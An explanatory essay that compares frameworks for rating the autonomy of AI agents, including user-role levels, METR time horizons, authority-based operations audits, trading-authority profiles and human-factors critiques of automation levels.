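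A new tool or environment can invalidate the certificate, and the developer must then repeat the procedure. Feng and colleagues suggest a faster route for minor updates, but renewals would still take a lot of time for a company that often changes its agent's model or tools.

A level 4 certificate would also not guarantee that a person approves anything, because Feng and colleagues count another AI agent as a possible user. They also point out that neighbouring levels can carry similar risks, so a lower certified level would not necessarily mean lower risk. If approval is a simple click, a level 4 agent that needs a user's approval to earn money is about as risky as a level 5 agent that can earn it on its own.

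Feng and colleagues propose an "assisted evaluation" to find an agent's level. The tester sets a pass mark for a group of tasks, and a person or another AI acts as the user. In the first round the user does nothing, and an agent that reaches the pass mark is at level 5. If it fails, the user gives approvals and refusals in the next round, then advice, and so on until the agent passes. The help it needed determines its level. They prefer this to inspecting the agent's code, which takes fewer resources but doesn't capture how user and agent interact.

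I think a careful developer would object that this test does not measure what the scale defines.

Feng and colleagues set out to separate autonomy from capability, but a test with a pass mark partly combines them again. An agent that leaves its user no way to intervene is at level 5 by definition, but if it does poor work alone, it fails the first round and can't be rated level 5. Raising the pass mark could also lower an agent's level even if its controls haven't changed. The test works better for a capable agent that waits for approval, which would stall in the first round and so not reach level 5.

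### Naming the AI's role instead

An earlier autonomy scale, in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), names the role of the AI rather than the user. It starts at 0 for work done without AI. The scale is separate from the paper's main ranking, which rates AI systems by how well they perform and over how wide a range of tasks.

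| Level | Feng and colleagues: the user is | Morris and colleagues: the AI is |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (no such level) | absent |
| 1 | an operator | a tool |
| 2 | a collaborator | a consultant |
| 3 | a consultant | a collaborator |
| 4 | an approver | an expert |
| 5 | an observer | an agent |

The two scales use "consultant" for different parties. For Morris and colleagues, the consultant is an AI that does substantial work only when a person calls on it, such as a language model that summarises documents on request. For Feng and colleagues, it is the user, whose preferences and expertise the agent seeks while it runs the project. A company that describes its product as working "at consultant level" could therefore mean that it works only on request, or that it runs a project and consults the user along the way.

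"Collaborator" means roughly the same on both scales but has a different level number on each. "Operator" refers to different things. Feng and colleagues use it for the user of the least autonomous kind of agent, whereas Zheng and colleagues call the agent itself a "junior operator" at the third of their five capability levels and a "senior operator" at the fourth.

The two scales also differ over capability. Morris and colleagues hold that better AI "unlocks" higher autonomy levels, and they estimate how good a system must be for each level to work. For the top level, they think it would likely need to be a general AI that outperforms at least 99% of skilled adults at most cognitive tasks. They don't think designers must use every level that capability unlocks, since someone learning to drive may still want a car that can't drive itself, even when other cars can drive themselves anywhere.

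Feng and colleagues argue that powerful models make for effective agents at every level, including the lowest. Developers have sold highly autonomous products without waiting for such capable AI, which lends the argument some support. In 2023 Morris and colleagues gave autonomous personal assistants as their example of the top level and marked it "not yet unlocked". By the end of 2025, Staufer and colleagues were rating Comet, a Perplexity browser that carries out tasks on the web, at levels 4 to 5 on Feng's scale. The two assessments are compatible, because Morris and colleagues were estimating when such systems would work well enough for people to adopt them.

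The top levels also differ in content. The fully autonomous AI that Morris and colleagues describe consults humans when appropriate. Feng and colleagues' level 5 gives the user no means of replying, so an agent that stops to consult its user can't be at that level and would probably be at level 4.

### How later frameworks changed the roles

Staufer and colleagues, including Feng, have probably made the widest use of the user-role scale so far, in their index of 30 agents. They gave most products a range of levels. Claude Code ranges from level 1 in its planning mode, where it resembles a simple chatbot, to level 4 with automatic approval switched on. ChatGPT Agent ranges from level 2 to level 4 and asks for approval before sensitive steps such as paying at a checkout.

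Platforms on which businesses build their own agents often have one range of levels for building an agent and another for running it. A customer using HubSpot's Breeze works at levels 1 to 3 while designing an agent, which can then run at level 5 whenever a change in the data triggers it. The one control that level 5 requires is an off-switch, but Staufer and colleagues found no documented way to stop a Breeze agent. They relied on public information and did not test the products, so an off-switch may exist.

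Liu and colleagues turned the roles into risk grades. An assessor assigns each agent one of the five levels. Levels 1 and 2 count as low risk, 3 and 4 as medium, and 5 as high. A level 5 agent is high risk overall, whatever its other scores. This is simple to apply, but it makes the largest distinction between levels 4 and 5, where Feng and colleagues warned that the risks can be similar. It also rates an agent in a sealed-off simulation as high risk if its user can only observe.

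Safin and Balta make two changes. They let the level vary from step to step within a single job. Adding a checkpoint to a step moves it towards level 4, and removing the checkpoint moves it towards level 5. They also allow the human to intervene at level 5, which Feng and colleagues rule out except through the off-switch. An agent that runs by itself under a supervisor who can correct it is therefore at level 5 for Safin and Balta but not for Feng and colleagues.

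Safin and Balta also dispute how far a developer can choose an agent's autonomy independently of what it can do. They argue that a more autonomous agent needs tighter limits on its actions, because a less involved person has fewer chances to correct its errors. Their argument is compatible with Feng and colleagues' claim that the same agent can be built at any level, but it implies that some of those versions would be unwise to deploy.

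The Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity at the University of California, Berkeley, published another variant in February 2026 in a risk-management profile for agents. According to PPC Land's *UC Berkeley unveils framework as AI agents threaten to outrun oversight* (2026), the profile has six levels, from level 0, where humans have direct control, to level 5, where users are observers. It calls for extra oversight at levels 4 and 5, including emergency shutdown and thorough activity logs.

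### When users don't play their part

A user in the role of approver may click "yes" without reading, or the agent may finish its work without meeting anything it needs to ask about. In either case the work proceeds much as it would at level 5. The agent still stays at level 4 because the levels of Feng and colleagues describe the design, just as a level 2 car stays at level 2 when its driver falls asleep. The level is therefore a poor guide to how much supervision an agent gets in practice.

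The user's settings matter as well as the developer's design. At level 4, the user must be able to customise when the agent asks for approval, and a user who sets very loose conditions can remove most of the requests. Feng and colleagues still require approval for consequential actions, but this again raises the problem of recognising which actions are consequential.

Users may not know which role they have. Lassiter and Bent describe a 2026 study by Shome and colleagues, which found that people were uncertain about their role in working with agents and that some misunderstood when they needed to take over. Staufer and colleagues worry that users may not expect a request to have consequences outside the conversation, because a chat product can answer a question at level 1 and act on the web at level 4 in the same window.

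*From Tool to Agent* (2026), a study of workers' needs, points out that the person using the agent may also have had no say in its level. An employer might turn off approvals for a whole department, leaving the staff as observers, while a manager who never opens the program remains responsible for the results. Feng and colleagues' scale records the staff's role but not the employer's decision or the manager's responsibility.

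It can even be unclear who made the initial request and is therefore the user. An incoming email can trigger some of the business agents in the index, and its sender may not know the agent exists. The best candidate is probably the employee who set up the trigger, but that employee may have left the company.

For products that offer several roles, Feng and colleagues' certificates would state only the maximum level, while the index gives a range. The maximum is useful to a regulator who wants to know how little supervision a product might have, but it gives little information about ordinary use. A range of 1 to 4 rules out only one of the five levels. Rating each mode or step separately, as Safin and Balta do, is more informative, but it does not give Claude Code a single level for a certificate.

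## Levels by what the agent can do and by what it may do

A programmer who turns off approvals in Claude Code moves it up the user-role scale without making it any better at programming. Some researchers think an autonomy level should describe ability, meaning how much the agent can accomplish without help. Others think it should describe authority, meaning what the agent may do without a new human decision. The two groups can therefore rank the same two agents in opposite orders.

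### Counting tasks

*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) defines five levels of autonomy. At level 1, a system automates a single task. At level 3, it performs most tasks independently but relies on a person for critical decisions. At level 5, it performs all tasks without oversight. Lassiter and Bent similarly define autonomy as an agent's capacity to operate without external guidance.

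An agent's level on such a scale depends on which tasks count. The Go program AlphaGo chooses every move itself, so it does its whole job, but that job is very narrow. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel allow for this by treating autonomy as one of four dimensions in an agent's profile, along with efficacy (how far the system can affect its surroundings), goal complexity, and generality (how wide a range of tasks it can handle). AlphaGo and a driverless taxi both make their own decisions within one narrow job, but the taxi has much more efficacy because it moves through real traffic.

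The autonomy levels describe supervision as well as ability. Suppose an agent could do every task well, but its owner insists on making the critical decisions. Its ability fits level 5 and its supervision fits level 3, and the wording of the levels doesn't specify which one determines the agent's level.

### Time horizons

The nonprofit METR measures ability more directly, by the length of task an agent can finish. Task length is the time a skilled person needs, regardless of how long the agent takes. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an agent's 50% time horizon as the task length at which the agent is expected to succeed half the time.

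To estimate it, METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt most of the tasks, and averages the times of those who succeed. The agent then attempts each task six times, with tools but no human help. METR fits a curve relating the agent's chance of success to task length, and finds the length at which that chance is 50%. For GPT-5, this was about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

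The best models had a horizon of about an hour in March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported that public models reached up to 27 hours and that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. The 27-hour figure comes from new, harder tasks, so the two horizons are only roughly comparable.

The trend is more certain than any single horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long human experts need. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. However, if the human times were all too long or all too short by the typical difference between people, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If the human times for the newer tasks are just as uncertain, a measured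 horizon of 27 hours could really be anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours.

METR explicitly rejects reading "27 hours" as the time an agent can safely run without supervision. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a task that takes a person 27 hours might take an agent a few. An agent could also run for a month on short, separate jobs and still have a short horizon, because METR counts a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times.

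The tasks are also tidier than most work, with clear instructions and an automatic way to check the result. METR has found that agents do worse on messier tasks. Task length is measured by how long a person takes, and that person is more like a new contractor than an employee who knows the project. A long horizon is therefore weak evidence that an agent could replace a particular member of staff.

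Time horizons fit quite well with the idea of autonomy as what an agent can accomplish unaided, since nobody helps the agent during a test. But they don't measure what its owner lets it do. An agent with a 27-hour horizon would have the same horizon even if it had to ask permission before running any command.

### Recognising a task that is too hard

The computer scientist Reuth Mirsky proposed six levels of autonomy in 2025, numbered 0 to 5. Unlike METR's tests, her levels depend partly on how an agent handles a task it can't do. To rise above level 2, an agent has to recognise when a situation is beyond its competence and hand control to a person.

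This can produce surprisingly low ratings. *Agents of Chaos*, a paper from February 2026, describes agents that sent email and ran shell commands (typed instructions to a computer's operating system) without help, but places them only at Mirsky's level 2. The same agents would rank high on a scale based on approvals, because they took real actions without waiting for approval.

Mirsky's requirement makes sense if autonomy means that people can leave an agent alone, even though an agent that hands over control gives up some independence. A new employee who reliably asks for help at the right moment needs less checking than one who never asks. Safin and Balta's escalations, in which the agent decides when to stop, also depend on the agent recognizing when it needs help.

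Time horizons don't capture this ability. METR measures whether the agent completes the task, so an agent that correctly reports that it is stuck scores no higher than one that confidently gives a wrong answer. A model could therefore double its horizon and stay at Mirsky's level 2.

### What the agent does without a new decision

Teams that run large online services have reason to focus on what an agent may do. When a shop's payment page fails, someone has to find the cause and then change the live system, and a wrong change can make the failure worse. *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (Zhao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) surveys the AI systems that help with this work and grades each one by the strongest action it takes without a new human decision.

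They then audited 22 systems that use language models. The last column of the table gives the number at each level.

| Level | What the system does | What the person does | Systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0. Offline analytic | Scores or ranks data that someone supplies | Interprets the result and acts | 0 |
| 1. Copilot | Retrieves, explains and recommends | Selects the evidence and carries out any action | 14 |
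| 2. Read-only investigator | Chooses its own queries and follows up the answers | Approves conclusions and makes all changes | 6 |
| 3. Supervised operator | Prepares an action, or carries it out after approval | Authorises the action | 0 |
| 4. Bounded closed loop | Detects a problem, investigates, and carries out reversible actions approved in advance | Sets the policy and reviews exceptions | 2 |

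The word "new" in the rule matters because a person has approved the actions at level 4 in advance. The woman's $300 limit for her travel agent is the same kind of approval.

Zhao and colleagues graded each system on what it did in its evaluation, regardless of what its designers hoped it would do. One system wrote repair scripts for servers, which an operator could eventually approve and run. It was graded level 1 because its evaluation tested only whether the scripts worked. Another system used a panel of AI agents that voted on the cause of a failure. It was also graded level 1, because the agents used only the evidence they were given.

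An agent's performance does not affect its level. The best agent tested on OpenRCA, a set of 335 failures, solved only 11.34% of them, but it was still at level 2 because it chose what to examine. Several systems that companies had deployed were at level 1 because a person chose the evidence and took the action.

The two systems at level 4, Nissist and STRATUS, have authority only within fixed limits. Nissist carries out the repairs that its software supports and passes the others to the engineer on call. Its evaluation involved 20 engineers and five incidents. STRATUS uses several read-only agents and one that makes repairs, and it has a mechanism to undo those repairs. Its developers tested it in simulated environments.

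Level 3 doesn't fit the rule well. A system that needs approval to act can only investigate and prepare an action without a new human decision, so a strict reading would put it close to level 2. Zhao and colleagues seem to place it higher because it can change a live service once someone agrees, which depends on what the system can access as well as on who decides.

### Authority that changes from hour to hour

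The audit gives each system one fixed level, but an organisation may want an agent's authority to depend on current conditions. Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, proposes a way to do this and illustrates it with software that trades shares. It includes a draft set of rules called the Trading Governance Profile, or TGP v0.1, which has five levels:

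- At A0, the agent may only observe.
- At A1, it may analyse, recommend and propose orders, but can't cause any consequential effect itself.
- At A2, it may take a consequential action after a person approves or something else outside the agent confirms it.
- At A3, it may take consequential actions by itself within set limits.
- At A4, it may also delegate some of its authority to other agents.

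Shajari applies these levels only to TGP and does not propose them as a universal scale. They are also separate from the list of actions an agent may take. In a sample profile, an agent may trade shares in three companies, with a maximum level of A3 and a limit of $30,000 per order. Orders above $20,000 need a person's approval. The agent can therefore place a $15,000 order by itself but has to wait for approval of a $25,000 one, even though its maximum level is A3 for both.

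The owner sets a ceiling on the agent's authority, and the software calculates how much of that authority the current evidence supports. In the sample profile, the evidence for trading without approval applies only to a particular version of the model, in fairly normal market conditions, with market data no more than 30 seconds old. If one of these requirements isn't met and no other evidence fills the gap, the agent drops to A1 and may only propose orders of up to $1,000. It can regain its authority when the evidence applies again.

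An agent may also lose the authority for an order after the software approves it. For example, the agent's limit might fall while an approved trade is waiting in a queue. Shajari's system gives each change in authority a new version number and rejects orders approved under an old one. In tests, it blocked such orders before they reached a simulated broker. The tests covered only trading, so they don't establish that the method would work as well elsewhere.

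Under this approach, learning can raise an agent's level of ability while lowering its level of authority. A trading agent might improve its methods by practising with pretend money, which would move it up a scale of ability. But the old safety tests covered the previous version, so Shajari would not assume that its authority carries over, and its owner might require approval for live trades until someone tests it again.

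Shajari's definition of "more authority" is also stricter than a list from A0 to A4 might suggest. One agent has at least as much authority as another only if it is at least as permissive in every respect, including how much it may spend, which shares it may trade and which approvals it needs. If one agent may place larger orders and another may trade more kinds of share, neither has more authority overall. An ordering like this, which leaves some pairs unranked, is called a partial order.

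### The reach of an agent's actions

Zhao and colleagues combine the need for approval with the power to change things, but Safin and Balta put these on separate scales. They keep Feng and colleagues' claim that autonomy is a design choice, and use "agency" for what a system can perceive and affect. It has five levels, which amount to a measure of reach:

| Level | What the agent can reach | Example |
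|---|---|---|
| 1 | Only the material in front of it | Summarises a document that someone pastes in |
| 2 | Safe local tools, with no access to outside systems | Checks a draft form for missing fields |
| 3 | Outside sources, which it can read but not change | Searches a database of court cases |
| 4 | Outside records, with changes that are easy to undo | Creates a case note that an official can amend |
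| 5 | Outside records, with changes that are costly to undo | Submits a final filing or makes a payment |

Safin and Balta stress that reversibility depends on the action itself, whoever approves it. Buying a non-refundable ticket is just as hard to undo whether the woman approves the purchase or her agent makes it while she sleeps. If she required approval for every purchase, the agent's autonomy would fall but its reach would stay the same. If she instead let it place only free holds on seats, its reach would fall from level 5 to level 4, and it could still work at night without her.

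Two of Safin and Balta's examples show how much an agent's autonomy and its reach can differ. A "Supertool" has little autonomy because an official triggers every step, but it has a long reach because it can update records or send formal notices. An "Autonomous Monitor" scans new legislation by itself and posts briefings to an internal page, so it has high autonomy, but it can't change any official record.

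On Zhao and colleagues' scale, the Monitor would be at about level 2 and the Supertool at about level 3. The Supertool would rank higher even though it waits for a person at every step, while the Monitor needs no prompting. This ranking is reasonable for an organisation worried about damage to its records, but strange if "autonomy" means acting without people.

### Two agents on the night shift

Imagine two agents that look after a shop's website overnight.

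The first agent can trace almost any fault to its cause, a job that might take a skilled engineer most of a day, and work out the repair. But the shop gives it read-only access, so it can only write a report for the engineer who arrives in the morning.

The second is a weak model whose only reliable skill is restarting a server that has stopped responding. Somebody in a hurry gave it an administrator's password, so it has access to change or delete anything on the servers without anyone's approval.

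| Scale | Capable agent, read-only access | Weak agent, administrator's access |
|---|---|---|
| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | 3 or higher | 1 |
| METR's time horizon | Several hours | A few minutes |
| Zhao and colleagues | 2 | 4 |
| TGP, applied by analogy | A1 | A3 |
| Safin and Balta: autonomy | 5 | 5 |
| Safin and Balta: reach | 3 | 5 |

The capable agent ranks higher than the weak one on the scales of ability and lower on the scales of authority. Safin and Balta's autonomy scale ranks them equally because both work through the night without consulting anyone. The weak agent's rating of 4 on Zhao and colleagues' scale is generous, since that level requires reversible actions, set limits and an off-switch, and the agent has none of these. Their scale has no level for an agent with that much authority and no safeguards.

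Ranking the agents by authority gives the shop's manager a better idea of what could go wrong tonight than ranking them by capability. The weak agent might misread a warning and delete the customer database, while the capable agent can at worst mislead the engineer who reads its report. Ranking by authority also suggests ways to reduce the risk, such as replacing the password with permission to restart servers and nothing else.

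Ability is a better guide than authority to what an agent could do if its restrictions changed or failed. Somebody could give a capable agent write access in a few seconds. That would raise its level of authority but not its ability, so anyone who had measured its ability would already know roughly what good or harm it could now do. This is one reason to test a model before deciding where to use it, and METR gives priority to tests that inform assessments of autonomy-related risks. Ability also matters to a buyer, because permission to repair a website is of little use to an agent that can't find the fault.

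Neither ranking is enough to decide whether the capable agent should get write access. An agent that diagnoses problems well may still make unsafe repairs, and having permission to make repairs doesn't show that it can make them safely. Zhao and colleagues would want a controlled comparison on live services that measured both recovery and harmful side effects. They found no such comparison for any of the 22 systems in their audit, and only one in the wider literature, for Narya, an older system that predicts failures in cloud computers and takes preventive action. Its developers measured the results in production over fifteen months, which was feasible partly because Narya could take only a few kinds of action.

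## The case against a single level

The ranking of the shop's two night-shift agents reverses when the scale measures authority instead of ability. A manager could pick the scale that suits the decision. Some engineers who work with aircraft, drones and power plants go further and argue that a system should not have a single level.

In *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012), the Defense Science Board, a committee that gives the US Department of Defense independent advice, told the department to abandon levels of autonomy. The board's task force had reviewed many department-funded studies of levels, and it found military services, and even groups within the same service, spending time and money on rival definitions.

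The board thought that military planners had misread Thomas Sheridan's levels. It believed Sheridan wanted a vocabulary for describing how a person and a machine were working together at a given moment, but planners used his levels as milestones for future vehicles. Developers then concentrated on what the vehicle could do alone and neglected the displays and controls that its operators needed. The board blamed this for designs that adapted badly to new conditions and needed extra staff to compensate.

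### Different functions and different moments

A system usually does several jobs at once, and people may be closely involved in one and absent from another. The board pointed out that such a system is at more than one level. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens's four stages solve only part of this problem, because a system can have several functions within one stage.

Several airlines that had given their pilots a fixed hierarchy of automation levels later dropped it, according to a 2013 US Federal Aviation Administration report cited by Jamieson and Skraaning in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*. Pilots can switch on the autopilot and the automatic throttle separately, and it isn't obvious which of the two, used alone, is the higher level. The revised policies let pilots use whatever combination suited the situation.

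The division of work between human and machine also changes during a job, as it does for airline pilots. A military drone might follow its planned route by itself, hand control to its operator when something unexpected appears, and fly home automatically if it loses its radio link. Its level of autonomy is lowest while the operator has control and highest after the link is lost, when nobody can intervene, so any single level describes only part of the flight.

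These two arguments are against giving a whole system a single level, but not against levels in general. SAE already assigns its driving levels to features instead of whole cars, and another scale could assign them to functions or moments. The board itself says Sheridan meant his levels to describe moments.

### Uneven steps

Autonomy levels are unevenly spaced, although their consecutive numbers make them look even. On Sheridan and Verplank's scale, the step from 5 to 6 determines whether the machine goes ahead when nobody answers. That is a much bigger change for the person in charge than the step from 7 to 8, which determines only whether the machine reports back without being asked.

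Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues, in *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"* (2013), doubt that the levels even have a consistent order. They separate two meanings of autonomy, self-sufficiency and self-directedness (freedom from outside control), which roughly match ability and authority. NASA's early Mars rovers were fairly self-sufficient but not very self-directed. They could have done more by themselves, but a large team of engineers directed them closely because a mistake would have been very expensive.

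The shop's agent has the opposite problem, because it is weak but has its administrator's password. Bradshaw and colleagues would call this over-trust and the rovers' case under-reliance. A scale that ranks one machine above the other doesn't help anyone correct either mistake.

In a 2018 exchange in the *Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making*, Christopher Miller objected to dividing automation into discrete levels. He argued that relationships between people and automation vary continuously and in several ways at once, while a level groups different relationships as if they were the same. He gave the example of an email filter, which might delete obvious spam unseen, move doubtful messages to a folder where the user can rescue them, and follow the user's own rules for certain senders. Calling the whole filter "level 7" would hide these differences, and so would assigning a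 separate level to each stage of its work.

Miller accepted that steps can be useful when they remove distracting detail. Kaber (2019), in *Some recent advances in human-automation interaction design methods and future research directions*, summarises Miller's view as a trade-off in which steps can bring out some causes and effects but leave out details that a designer needs. A buyer comparing twenty products might reasonably accept that trade-off, but the engineer who has to build the filter could not.

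### The work left for people

A machine with a higher level of autonomy doesn't always need fewer people. Bradshaw and colleagues argue that automation changes the human's work instead of simply removing it. The owner of a household robot, for example, has to supervise it, which takes different skills from doing the housework.

MIT AgeLab's *Towards a Human Centric Taxonomy of Automation Types* (2018) lists some of the skills that supervising automation requires, including interpreting large amounts of machine data quickly, paying attention for long periods, and staying in practice at the manual task. If a level just means "the human supervises," an employer can't use it to tell which of these skills a particular job needs.

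The work left to people can also get harder as the level rises. Endsley, in *Situation Awareness and the Future of Automation*, calls this the "automation conundrum". The more automation a system has, and the more reliable that automation is, the less likely its overseers are to notice critical information and take over when they have to.

Level 3 means different work for drivers and surgeons. *INSYTE* (Porter, Calinescu and colleagues, 2025) adds that a level 3 ship on one maritime scale, unlike a level 3 car, doesn't rely on a person as its fallback.

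Jamieson and Skraaning ran into another problem while working on plans for highly automated nuclear plants. They had to decide whether operators should deal with many separate automated agents or with one that coordinated the rest, and whether one crew member or the whole crew should communicate with it. They found no useful guidance on either question in the research on levels. A company that runs a team of software agents has to make much the same choices.

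### Whether levels predict anything

David Kaber, who had devised a ten-level scale with Endsley, opened the 2018 exchange. He accepted that experiments on levels had given inconsistent results, but he wanted to keep levels because they were convenient and designers had nothing better. He proposed more detailed levels, with descriptions of how people respond to each.

Jamieson and Skraaning replied that after 65 years it was time to consider giving up on levels. They examined a 2014 review by Onnasch and colleagues, which combined 18 experiments and found that levels did predict human performance. Only four of those experiments had included participants who weren't students. Jamieson and Skraaning looked at those four alongside their own experiment, in which licensed nuclear operators worked in a full simulator.

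The five experiments showed no consistent pattern. As automation increased, routine performance of the main task got worse in one, improved in another, and showed no trend in the other three. In the nuclear experiment, the operators' awareness of the situation improved with more automation, although designers usually worry that it will decline. Jamieson and Skraaning suspected that the concept of levels was faulty, so more data would not fix it. They also described a 2014 workshop on automated oil drilling where a speaker asked whether anyone found levels useful and nobody said yes.

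Five experiments on very different tasks are too few to establish that levels never predict performance in complex work. Levels could also describe a system accurately without predicting performance. "It acts unless someone vetoes" may be true of a system, and important to a lawyer, even if it can't be used to predict how well the operator will perform. According to Kaber's summary, another contributor, Mary Cummings, thought levels were no use in design beyond classifying systems. This criticism matters less for AI agents, since classification is much of what their levels are for.

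Endsley and Christopher Wickens both defended levels in the exchange, though neither thought they were enough on their own. In Kaber's summary, Endsley found levels useful but wanted a model that covered more of the designer's decisions. In her model, the level is one of several choices, along with which functions to automate, when to automate them, and how to design the interface.

In *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, Wickens (2017) defended a combined measure called the degree of automation, which increases with higher levels or when automation extends to later stages such as deciding and acting. His model describes a trade-off between routine performance and recovery from failures, like the one Endsley and Kaber found. He argued that simplifying the model in some respects and elaborating it in others would answer some of Kaber's concerns. One reason he gave for elaborating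 it was that people's responses sometimes change abruptly between levels, which also supports the objection about uneven steps.

A year later, Kaber combined several of these proposals. He recommended using levels early, to identify feasible ways to divide the work, and then adding other methods as the design became more detailed.

### Profiles instead of levels

The main alternative is a profile, which scores several features of a system separately. An early example is ALFUS (Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems), a 2005 framework for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Porter and colleagues describe its three dimensions as mission complexity, environmental complexity, and independence from a human operator.

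The first two dimensions put the third in context. Cihon and colleagues quote NIST's definition of a fully autonomous system as one "expected to accomplish its mission, within a defined scope, without human intervention". A robot that patrols an empty, fenced yard could meet that definition. A buyer would know from its low scores for mission and environment not to expect it to cope on a city street.

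Profiles have since become more detailed. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's profile has four dimensions, and Cihon and colleagues scored software agents on five attributes. GPT-Academic, one of the ten applications they scored, got the highest autonomy rating for the actions it could take, its access to its surroundings and the lack of limits on how its agents interact. It got the lowest autonomy rating for human involvement, because it always consults its user.

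Porter and colleagues' framework, INSYTE, scores systems from 0 to 5 on each of eight axes and displays the scores on a radar chart. They illustrate it with parts of an automated driving system. The table compares a simple emergency brake with early-stage software for crossing road junctions.

| Axis | What a high score means | Emergency brake | Junctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underspecification | It works from broad goals, not explicit rules | 1 | 3 |
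| Adaptiveness | It copes with change, including the unforeseen | 2 | 5 |
| Breadth | It does many kinds of task | 1 | 5 |
| Depth | Its tasks have many complex steps | 2 | 5 |
| Environmental diversity | Many kinds of things interact around it | 2 | 5 |
| Environmental dynamism | Its surroundings change quickly and often | 2 | 5 |
| Independence from intervention | Nobody has to step in | 3 | 1 |
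| Independence from oversight | Nobody has to watch | 2 | 0 |

The junction software does much harder work than the brake, but it needs frequent help and constant supervision. The brake does one simple thing, mostly without help. A single level can't show both how difficult a system's work is and how much help it needs.

Even scores on eight axes can fail to show that an agent needs approval before it acts. Porter and colleagues also score CLARA, a medical assistant that phones patients. Its most advanced version can order tests and prescribe medicine, but a clinician has to sign off on these actions. It still gets 5 for independence from intervention because nobody steps in during the call. It gets 1 for independence from oversight because it needs regular review, but a reader can't tell from that score that a clinician must approve a prescription before the assistant can issue it.

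### Turning a profile back into one number

People who want a single number may average a profile. Suppose that two software agents are each scored from 0 to 5 on ALFUS's three dimensions. The first files invoices every night without supervision. The second fixes faults in unfamiliar programs but asks before each command.

| | Invoice agent | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| Mission complexity | 1 | 3 |
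| Environmental complexity | 1 | 2 |
| Human independence | 4 | 1 |
| **Average with equal weights** | **2** | **2** |
| Average if independence counts double | 2.5 | 1.75 |
| Average if mission complexity counts double | 1.75 | 2.25 |

With equal weights, the agents tie at 2, although they have almost nothing in common. Doubling the weight on independence raises the invoice agent's average to (1 + 1 + 4 + 4) ÷ 4 = 2.5 and ranks it higher, while doubling the weight on mission complexity ranks the coding agent higher. More generally, if the weights are *m* for mission, *e* for environment and *h* for independence, the invoice agent ranks higher whenever 3*h* is greater than 2*m* + *e*. The order therefore depends on what the person choosing the weights cares about.

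Averaging also treats all the steps as the same size. If the step from 3 to 4 on independence is twice as large as the others, the invoice agent's 4 should count as 5. Its average then rises to 2.33, which breaks the tie.

The same reversal happens in Porter and colleagues' driving example. The junction software averages 3.625 over all eight axes and the emergency brake 1.875. On the two independence axes alone, the brake averages 2.5 and the junction software 0.5. If weight is split equally between the two independence axes and equally among the other six, the brake ranks higher overall once the independence axes get more than 60% of the total weight.

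Changing the weights can reverse the ranking of two systems only when each scores higher than the other on at least one axis, as with the brake and the junction software. Shajari's partial order leaves such pairs unranked. Porter and colleagues score four versions of a robot that inspects solar farms, and each version scores at least as high as the previous one on every axis, so no set of positive weights can put an earlier version above a later one.

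Porter and colleagues don't give any axis priority, but they suggest that regulators and insurers could calculate an overall risk score from a profile. To do that, a regulator or insurer would have to choose and defend the weights.

### What profiles cost

Profiles take more work to produce and read than a single level. INSYTE allows about 1.7 million combinations of scores, and Porter and colleagues recommend that people with different kinds of expertise do the scoring together. They asked 16 researchers and practitioners to try it, and 15 thought it could be useful in their work. Some found it hard to choose between neighbouring scores, particularly for breadth and depth.

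These were specialists, and members of the public may want much less detail. MIT AgeLab, concerned that consumers were confused about vehicle automation, proposed two categories, driving and riding. These leave out nearly everything in a profile, but they are enough for the person in the front seat to know whether they have to drive.

Profiles are also awkward to write into rules. California's testing permits could depend on a car's SAE level because that is one number to compare with a threshold. A regulator using INSYTE would need a threshold for each axis, a formula that combines the axes, or a list of dangerous combinations, and each of these would give companies more to dispute.

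Under Liu and colleagues' rule, even one top score makes an agent high risk. The rule needs no weights, but it can flag too many systems. It would flag five of the 11 systems that Porter and colleagues score in their worked examples. One of the five is the second version of the solar-farm robot, which a human operator regularly monitors. Its only top score, a 5, is for working among people, animals and changing light.

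A rule with a narrow purpose may need only one part of the profile. A bank that wants a person to approve every payment can require that without working out how many kinds of task its agent can do.

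## Who started the action and who authorised it

A bank that requires a person to approve every payment has decided who authorises payments, but not who starts them. An employee might tell the agent to pay an invoice, or the agent might find the invoice in an inbox and propose paying it. Both payments satisfy the bank's rule, but the agent takes much more initiative in the second case.

Initiation is the event or choice that starts an action, and authorisation is a person's permission for it. Many disagreements between autonomy scales arise because their designers combined the two differently. Both also have several parts, which people rarely specify when they call an action "autonomous".

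### Layers of initiation

Before an agent acts, it needs a goal, a trigger that starts the work on a given day, a plan, and a choice of individual steps. A person can supply some of these and the agent the rest. In the travel example, they are divided as follows.

| Layer | A: bought at 2 a.m. | B: approved with a tap | C: "book the 9:40" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | The woman, in March | The woman, in March | The woman, that day |
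| Trigger | A cancellation that the agent noticed | A problem that the agent noticed | Her message |
| Plan | The agent decided to buy another flight | The agent decided to propose another flight | The woman decided to fly at 9:40 |
| Step | The agent picked the flight and paid | The agent picked the flight, and paid once she agreed | The agent worked out how to book it |

Strictly speaking, the trigger in A was the airline's cancellation, which neither the woman nor her agent chose. The agent noticed it and treated it as a reason to act. A clock, an incoming email or a falling share price can trigger an agent in the same way.

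*Agency and Autonomy* (Luck and d'Inverno, 1995) defines autonomy by where goals come from. It describes a hierarchy of objects, agents and autonomous agents. An agent is an object with a goal. An autonomous agent also has motivations, which let it generate its own goals instead of only taking them from others. Under this definition, the travel agent program is an agent but not an autonomous one, because the woman supplied its goal. Buying a ticket at 2 a.m. was a smaller goal that the program derived from hers.

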